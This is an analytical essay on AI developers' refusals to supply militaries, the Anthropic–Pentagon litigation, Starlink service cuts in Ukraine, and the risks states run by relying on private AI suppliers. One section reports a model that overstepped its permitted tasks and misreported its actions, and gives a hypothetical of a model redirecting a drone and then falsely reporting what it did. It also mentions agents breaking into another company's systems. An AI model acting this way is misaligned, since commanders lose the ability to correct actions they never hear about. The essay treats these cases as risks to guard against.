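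Even someone who cares only about results should ask how likely it is that another company would supply the model instead. Suppose five companies could supply a model for an autonomous drone. One refuses, and each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. There is then a 94% chance that at least one of them will supply the model, so the refusal will probably achieve nothing. If two of the four have publicly ruled it out, the chance falls to 75%. Refusals therefore make one another more effective, and a company that refuses early may influence those that decide later.

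A refusal can also cause delay or change the terms on which others sell. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the sale of its drugs to stop American states using them in executions, as other manufacturers had done. These restrictions made executions slower and more difficult but didn't end them. Some states postponed executions, others found new suppliers, and in 2024 Alabama killed a prisoner with nitrogen gas instead.

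Google's refusal had less effect, since the Pentagon built Maven without Google. Anthropic's refusal had mixed results. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" standard that Anthropic had rejected, but OpenAI's contract mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it might not have done so without the public argument.

Companies like to point out that refusing could also leave civilians worse off, because a careless supplier may replace a careful one that leaves. In some cases this is a serious reason to stay. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and the argument would then justify all of them in supplying anything.

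### When the maker knows that the product is unreliable

Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the department ran its operations. Knowledge of its own product gives a supplier its strongest reason to object. A crane maker that knows its crane tips over at ten tonnes must tell the buyer, and doing so doesn't interfere with how the buyer runs the building site. In the story of the green coaches, the developer knew that its footage was four years old, and a warning might have saved 31 people.

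A maker's duty to warn about its product doesn't automatically give it a right to forbid certain uses. A drug company must disclose side effects, but American doctors may prescribe its drug for uses the regulator never approved. The Pentagon could claim the same freedom, especially since it tests every version of Claude before using it. It has soldiers to protect and may reasonably accept a risk that a company would not.

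However, the patient can refuse the drug, while people near an autonomous weapon bear a risk that the buyer has accepted for them. A supplier can therefore reasonably withhold a product from a use in which it expects grave mistakes, even when an informed buyer wants to go ahead. If the Pentagon's tests showed under realistic conditions that a model could do the task safely, this reason for refusing would no longer apply, and Anthropic would have to rely on conscience instead.

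The argument also covers surveillance less well, because Anthropic mainly objected to the use itself rather than warning about the product. It did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main worry was that mass surveillance would work.

In its case against Anthropic, the government argued that Claude was unreliable. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both sides therefore agreed that the model was unpredictable, but Anthropic feared that it would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse when soldiers needed it. The government conceded in California that the Pentagon's fear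 applies to any company's model.

### What the limits would have meant at Minab

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in American targeting. He said Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab. If it had, he said, that would not have breached the company's limits.

On the public evidence, he was right about the limits. One concerns weapons that attack without a human decision, but people approved the targets in Iran. The other protects Americans from surveillance, so it did not cover the children in Minab, who were not Americans. Anthropic's terms expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, which can include deciding what a building is.

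The remark shows how little of military AI such limits cover. The best-documented dangers come from people who approve too many targets too quickly, or who rely on software to detect outdated information. Neither of Anthropic's limits addresses these dangers. They were meant for a future in which models attack or watch people without a human decision, and they could be valuable there. But a reader who heard only that Anthropic had defied the Pentagon over AI in war could easily make the mistake of thinking it had refused to help choose targets.

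Amodei's first answer may be the more important one, because a company that can't tell whether its model was used in a strike can't tell whether anyone has broken its rules. It would have to learn of a violation from a journalist, a whistleblower or the customer.

Anthropic could have written limits that would have mattered in Minab, such as requiring planners to check a satellite image less than a month old before Claude could list a building as a target. But that rule would have told the military how to run its targeting, which is much closer to what Hegseth accused the company of. A supplier's rules take over more of the commander's job as they do more to protect civilians from human mistakes. A supplier could instead warn every operator that its model does not check whether the database is current. This would take no decision away from anyone, and some officials blamed the mistaken belief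 that the model did check for part of what went wrong.

### Supplying nothing

People who think that technology companies should stay out of war altogether can cite Minab. They can argue that the only limit that works is not to sell, because a maker can't control a general-purpose model on a classified network. On this view, the maker can't see the prompts or enforce the contract, and it faces strong pressure to drop inconvenient promises, as Google did with its pledge. It also has no say over which wars the state fights, so a company that wanted to help defend Europe may end up helping to bomb Iran.

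Many employees can also complain that they joined to build a search engine or a chatbot and, unlike soldiers, never agreed to take part in war. A company that signs a secret contract may not even tell them what their work is for.

The argument is too broad if it applies to every army. A company that refuses all military customers also refuses Ukraine, and its refusal can lead to deaths just as its product can. It is also hard to say what counts as supplying an army. Armies buy word processors and electricity, and few people think a power company should disconnect a barracks.

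Under a more defensible version, the company would supply its models only to states and for purposes it has good reason to trust, and would stop when that trust ends. This is harder to carry out than a complete ban or a promise to support all lawful uses, as Anthropic's phase-out shows. While Anthropic was disputing the government's demands in court, the military was using its model in a war, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the transition.

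The case for refusing is simpler for individual engineers. An engineer who thinks a project is wrong can ask for other work or resign, and a decent employer would let her transfer without penalty. American law is stricter with soldiers, who must object to all wars, not just one, to count as conscientious objectors. An engineer has signed no commitment to serve. Her influence depends mainly on how hard she is to replace. Google gave in to its staff in 2018, but in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Employees now also support protests beyond their own companies. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

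### Buying elsewhere and punishing

A state that dislikes a supplier's terms may buy from another. Nobody in the litigation disputes this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The dispute is over how much further the government may go.

| Measure | Would it reduce a military risk? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Yes, if it can't accept the terms | The California court left it free to do so |
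| Contractors may not use Claude in military systems | Possibly, since Claude also reaches the military through other companies | Unlawful under one law in California, lawful under another in Washington |
| No federal agency may use Claude | Not at agencies with no part in national security | The California court ruled it unlawful |
| No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | No | The government conceded that it had no legal basis |

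The second measure has the most serious defence. Other companies build Claude into the systems they sell to the Pentagon, so the department could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on it. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Secretary's judgement of the risk was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would violate its terms. A refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. In the majority's view, the law didn't require hostile intent, because a model can fail when soldiers need it even if its maker means well. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did.

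The evidence looks weaker in the California ruling. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped to solve the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges in Washington nevertheless found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it in an update. On that reasoning, almost any AI developer could be a risk, and the government would decide which ones to exclude.

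Risk can't explain the fourth measure at all. If a company sells boots to the army and uses Claude to answer its customers' emails, making it give up Claude protects no soldier, but it takes a customer from Anthropic and warns other suppliers not to refuse. Judge Lin remarked in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (Fortune, 2026). In August she concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which would be odd if the Pentagon suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

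Her ruling protects companies less than it may seem to. Its constitutional part rests largely on what Anthropic said about its limits, so it protects a supplier that criticises the government more clearly than one that refuses quietly. A company that refused quietly would have to rely on ordinary procurement rules, which leave the Secretary a great deal of discretion under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law. Anthropic called this "virtually unchecked power" in its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

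The line is easier to draw morally than legally. A company wrongs nobody by turning down an offer, so the state has nothing to punish, though it may do whatever it needs to avoid relying on a supplier it doesn't trust. It goes too far when it harms the company only to make the next one agree. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that developers have a reason not to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Developers would also have a reason to keep quiet about what their models can't do, and an officer approving targets needs to know that more than almost anything else the company could tell him.

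## What does a state risk by relying on private AI developers?

An officer who approves targets with a language model's help seldom deals with the company that trained it. She usually gets the model through other firms, each of which has some influence over what appears on her screen.

### From the developer to the targeting screen

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains a general-purpose model, which is stored as a large file of learned numbers called weights. A cloud provider runs the model on its servers, some on classified networks with no connection to the internet. An integrator such as Palantir connects it to the military's maps, sensor feeds and databases, and writes standing instructions that accompany every question. The military user types a question and reads the answer. Claude was supplied to American systems this way. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that Palantir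 would offer Claude within Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers.

| | Can change | Can inspect | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, by issuing a new version | Weights, training data and its own test results, but usually not prompts on a classified network | A model on servers it controls, but not a copy on a network it can't reach |
| Cloud provider | Which version runs, if the contract lets it | The servers' activity | The servers |
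| Integrator | The standing instructions, the data the model can search, and which model the software uses | Prompts and answers, if the military allows it | The model's link to the targeting software |
| Military user | The wording of a question and some settings | Answers, and the results of the military's own tests | Its own use of the model |

One company can therefore change the model's answers without the others noticing. Suppose an integrator shortens the model's standing instructions and drops a line telling it to flag old imagery. The weights stay the same, so the developer sees no change, but the analyst stops getting those warnings.

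In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the United States now depends on a technology it can't replicate or easily give up (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

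### Starlink and the power to switch off

The best-documented case of a supplier's leverage over an army at war involves satellites rather than AI. Ukrainian forces command units and steer drones using Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Ілон Маск отримав надзвичайний вплив на війну в Україні через Starlink*, a Головне в Україні article relaying The Atlantic, reports that no other network could replace Starlink quickly and that the head of one Ukrainian aid fund puts the number of terminals in the war zone above 250,000. A small share of the terminals use Starshield, a military version that runs partly on the same satellites.

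In September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to a Reuters investigation in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink for aiming struggled (Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025)). Musk reportedly feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson despite the cut (Ukranews' *Musk ordered to shut down Starlink in Ukraine during 2022 counteroffensive*).

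On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones lost their connection without warning. Service had returned by 15 October, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled missions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). A speed cap like this leaves supply robots and headquarters connected but cuts off attack drones. It also cuts off many interceptors, because the Russian Shahed attack drones they chase fly at about 185 kilometres an hour. On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry reported that Starlink and Starshield worked above 400 kilometres an hour again (The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026)). In November President Zelensky reported new limits over occupied territory.

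More than a month later, the public still doesn't know who ordered the cap. The accounts below come from four news articles. Mediasat's *Starshield для України обмежили за наказом Білого дому* (2026) and h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) both relay Reuters, and Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026) relays CNN. The fourth is IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026).

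| Who | Account of the Starshield cap |
|---|---|
| Musk | The US military sets the limits and the president approves them |
| President Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| The White House | A "technical malfunction" |
| Three officials, to Reuters | The White House told the Pentagon to limit the service |
| Some Trump officials, reported by CNN | Musk acted alone |

(Musk does admit restricting the commercial service, on the grounds that Ukraine broke its terms by using it for attacks. Ukrainian officials deny this.)

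The cap affected drone crews in the same way under every account of who was responsible, but the remedy depends on which account is true. If Musk acted alone, one businessman overrode his own government's policy, and that government could stop him with a stricter contract. If the White House gave the order, a stricter contract with Washington would make things worse for Ukraine. The cap came while Trump was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

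In *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (Alpert, 2026), a researcher at the University of Melbourne compares privately supplied technology to a subscription. A country that bought an aircraft could once fly it as it liked, but it can use a service only as long as the seller consents. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Zelensky asked American officials to help him get Musk's permission to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia.

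SpaceX's control over Starlink has also helped Ukraine. When Russian units began fitting smuggled terminals to their drones, Ukraine asked SpaceX for help. The company first capped the speed of every terminal in Ukraine, then allowed only registered ones to connect. *Musk vypnul ruské armádě přístup ke Starlinku, nastává panika* (Chundryl, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials who said that Russian units then lost contact with their commanders along parts of the front and paused some attacks. SpaceX also supplied thousands of terminals in 2022, when nobody else could have. Ukraine was almost certainly better off with Starlink than without it. If it made a mistake, it was letting so many weapons depend on a single network with no fallback.

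An army that uses a language model through a company's cloud can lose access in the same way. A copy on the army's own computers is much safer in this respect, though it slowly becomes outdated if the developer stops sending updates.

### Evidence that investigators can't get

When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators may need to know which version of a model was running, what its standing instructions were, what data it was trained on, and which faults its developer had already found. The companies hold much of this information and can call it a trade secret, and the army can classify the rest.

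American criminal courts have already ruled on the state's use of software whose developers kept its workings secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a prison sentence that drew partly on a computer's estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending, although the maker kept its formula secret. In 2021, by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to show the defence the source code of its DNA software, on condition that the defence kept the code confidential.

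The New Jersey ruling suggests how to respond to secrecy. Companies have a fair interest in hiding their methods from competitors, and an army has a stronger interest in hiding a system's weaknesses from the enemy. Neither interest requires hiding this information from a judge or an inspector with a security clearance, but someone with authority has to insist on seeing it.

Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate slowdowns of Starlink service to Ukraine, but he declined and referred them to the Air Force (Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026); LB.ua). Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, said that SpaceX had given his staff no substantive briefing, and on 20 November he warned that he might stop supporting money for SpaceX's government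 systems. The same day, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever it considers privileged (summarised in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)). A developer that wanted to tell Congress how the military had used its model might now need the White House's consent.

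### Faults that the buyer can't see

Suppose a model makes a particular grave mistake once in 10,000 answers. If the developer's public version answers 100 million questions a day, it makes the mistake about 10,000 times a day, and the developer has a good chance of hearing about it. An army that tests the model on 2,000 questions has only an 18% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. For a 95% chance, it would need to ask about 30,000 questions and check every answer.

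The developer also knows what went into the training data and how earlier versions failed. If buyers can't tell a careful developer's model from a careless one's, they won't pay more for the careful one, and competitors will avoid the expense of taking care. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars as his example.

A private supplier may know of a defect in its product and not tell the state. In 2018 the Japanese company Toyobo paid $66 million to settle claims over a fibre in bulletproof vests that the American government had bought. The Justice Department alleged that Toyobo had known for years that heat and humidity weakened the fibre. Toyobo did not admit liability.

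*Taming the Killer Robot*, by Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, argues that companies working for democratic states have the strongest motives to find and abandon untrustworthy weapons, and that those states' armed forces test new technology thoroughly. This is plausible when a failure is easy to trace, as when a missile explodes in its tube and damages its maker's reputation. But if a model mislabels one building in 10,000, the error may damage only the analyst's reputation, not the developer's.

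Even the developer sometimes doesn't know what its own systems have done. OpenAI learned only a week afterwards that its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). An army also knows things that its supplier doesn't, including where it will use the model. Neither can judge the risk well alone, so a contract that stops them from sharing what they know is dangerous.

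### Who gains from a fast sale

A developer is paid when the military adopts its model, but people near a mistaken strike suffer most of the harm if the model is bad. The developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well the model works. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, an American company, of deceiving schools about how well its AI scanners detected weapons, and Evolv settled. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. An army would find such exaggeration harder to detect than a school would, because a school can search bags by hand and count what the scanner missed, while an army can rarely check every building its software labelled.

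A supplier can also profit from a crisis. Minval Politika's *Украина нарушила запрет Маска* reports that SpaceX offered the Pentagon a far more expensive contract during the October disruption. Ordinary Starlink can cost $30 a month per terminal, compared with up to $25,000 for Starshield. The article also relays The Atlantic's suggestion that Musk may want to push Ukraine and its allies towards the more expensive service, though the price difference does not prove that this is his motive.

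Companies sometimes choose caution over speed. In August OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons while it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Investors may also punish a company for a scandal, which gives it a reason to be careful. Some of the pressure to hurry comes from the Pentagon, whose political leaders have demanded faster adoption. A supplier that asked for six more months of testing could lose the contract to a competitor.

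### Models that go beyond their instructions

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In tests, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and it sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*).

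Armies face this tension with soldiers too, because they want them to show initiative. A sergeant who finds a bridge destroyed should look for another crossing, but she knows which orders allow that, and she reports what she did.

Suppose an officer asks a model to list the missile launchers in her sector. The model finds too little footage, so it redirects a neighbouring unit's drone, then reports that it used only existing images. The neighbouring unit loses its view of a road for an hour, and neither officer knows why. The false report does more damage than the redirected drone, because it hides what happened from the commander. She can correct a subordinate who exceeds his orders and admits it, but she can't correct something she hasn't heard about, and it is hard to hold her responsible for it afterwards.

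An army can reduce this risk without trusting the model. Separate software that the model can't alter can limit which systems the model reaches and record everything it does there. A person can approve any step that commits another unit or a weapon. These safeguards slow the model down, and an army that buys AI for speed will be tempted to remove them.

No public evidence shows that a model in a targeting system has behaved like this. OpenAI was testing a product for ordinary users, and it found the problem before release. However, if the developer had tested less or had not disclosed the problem, a military customer would have had to find it itself.

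### Several suppliers, or one of your own

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, addresses several of these risks. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt models from several companies. Agencies may also adapt open-source AI or build their own. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that US forces rely on. The White House also wants standard testing methods and "steerable" models, whose behaviour users can shape towards a given set of objectives.

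Having several suppliers helps most when they are likely to fail independently. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in 1,000. If all three depend on one cloud provider with a 2% chance of failing, the chance is at least one in 50. Switching suppliers also takes time, because operators are used to how one model behaves and testers must start again with the next.

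The memorandum partly undermines its aim. It requires agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with its policies, and allows exceptions of at most a year. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring read this as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. After the dispute with Anthropic, Michael Horowitz questioned how the country would benefit from losing one of the leading developers.

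A state that owns its model doesn't risk a developer switching it off. Building a narrow model is affordable, and Ukraine already trains its own recognition software on battlefield footage. Building a general-purpose model that rivals the best commercial ones costs far more. A state can more cheaply get an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can take that copy back. But the enemy can download it too and search it for weaknesses. The developer also usually keeps the training data private, and the weights alone don't show what the model will do.

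### Tests, lawsuits and statutes

Giving the state a right to test the system would deal more directly with hidden faults. A contract could also require the developer to share its own failure reports, give notice of every new version, and let inspectors see the logs after a mistaken strike. The Pentagon's responsible AI office is short-staffed and would struggle to use such rights now, so funding for testers is as important as the rights themselves.

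Liability could make developers more forthcoming, but American law shields military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, the Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of any danger that it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition encourages suppliers to disclose known dangers, but it also gives them a reason not to look for others, since they only have to disclose what they know. Foreign victims have even less chance of winning. In 1992 an American appeals court threw out a suit against the government and the makers of the USS Vincennes's combat system, brought by families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the ship shot down.

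Nguyen argues that Congress should write the limits on national security AI into law. In his view, the memorandum gives the government control of a deployed model but leaves open who decides what the model may lawfully do. A statute would bind every supplier equally, so none would lose business by obeying it. The advocacy group EPIC also objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy, whose framework banned certain uses and required extra checks on others, without creating a comparable framework (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)). Trump's memorandum did order officials to write a new policy on governing such systems within 90 days, which could restore some of those checks. Horowitz sees more continuity than change between the two policies, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a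 policy of responsible AI.

None of this would protect Ukraine, because the rule against disabling a system protects American forces and allows changes that the American government approves. According to Reuters, that is roughly what happened to Starshield. An ally needs its own enforceable contract, a copy of the system on its own machines, or another supplier. LB.ua reports that after the October cap, the Finnish satellite company Iceye, Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry agreed to explore an independent satellite network for the country. IO+'s *Starlink incident exposes Europe’s dependence* (2026) warns that European alternatives to American satellites, cloud services and AI will take years and a great deal of money, and in the meantime Ukraine's drones still use Musk's network.
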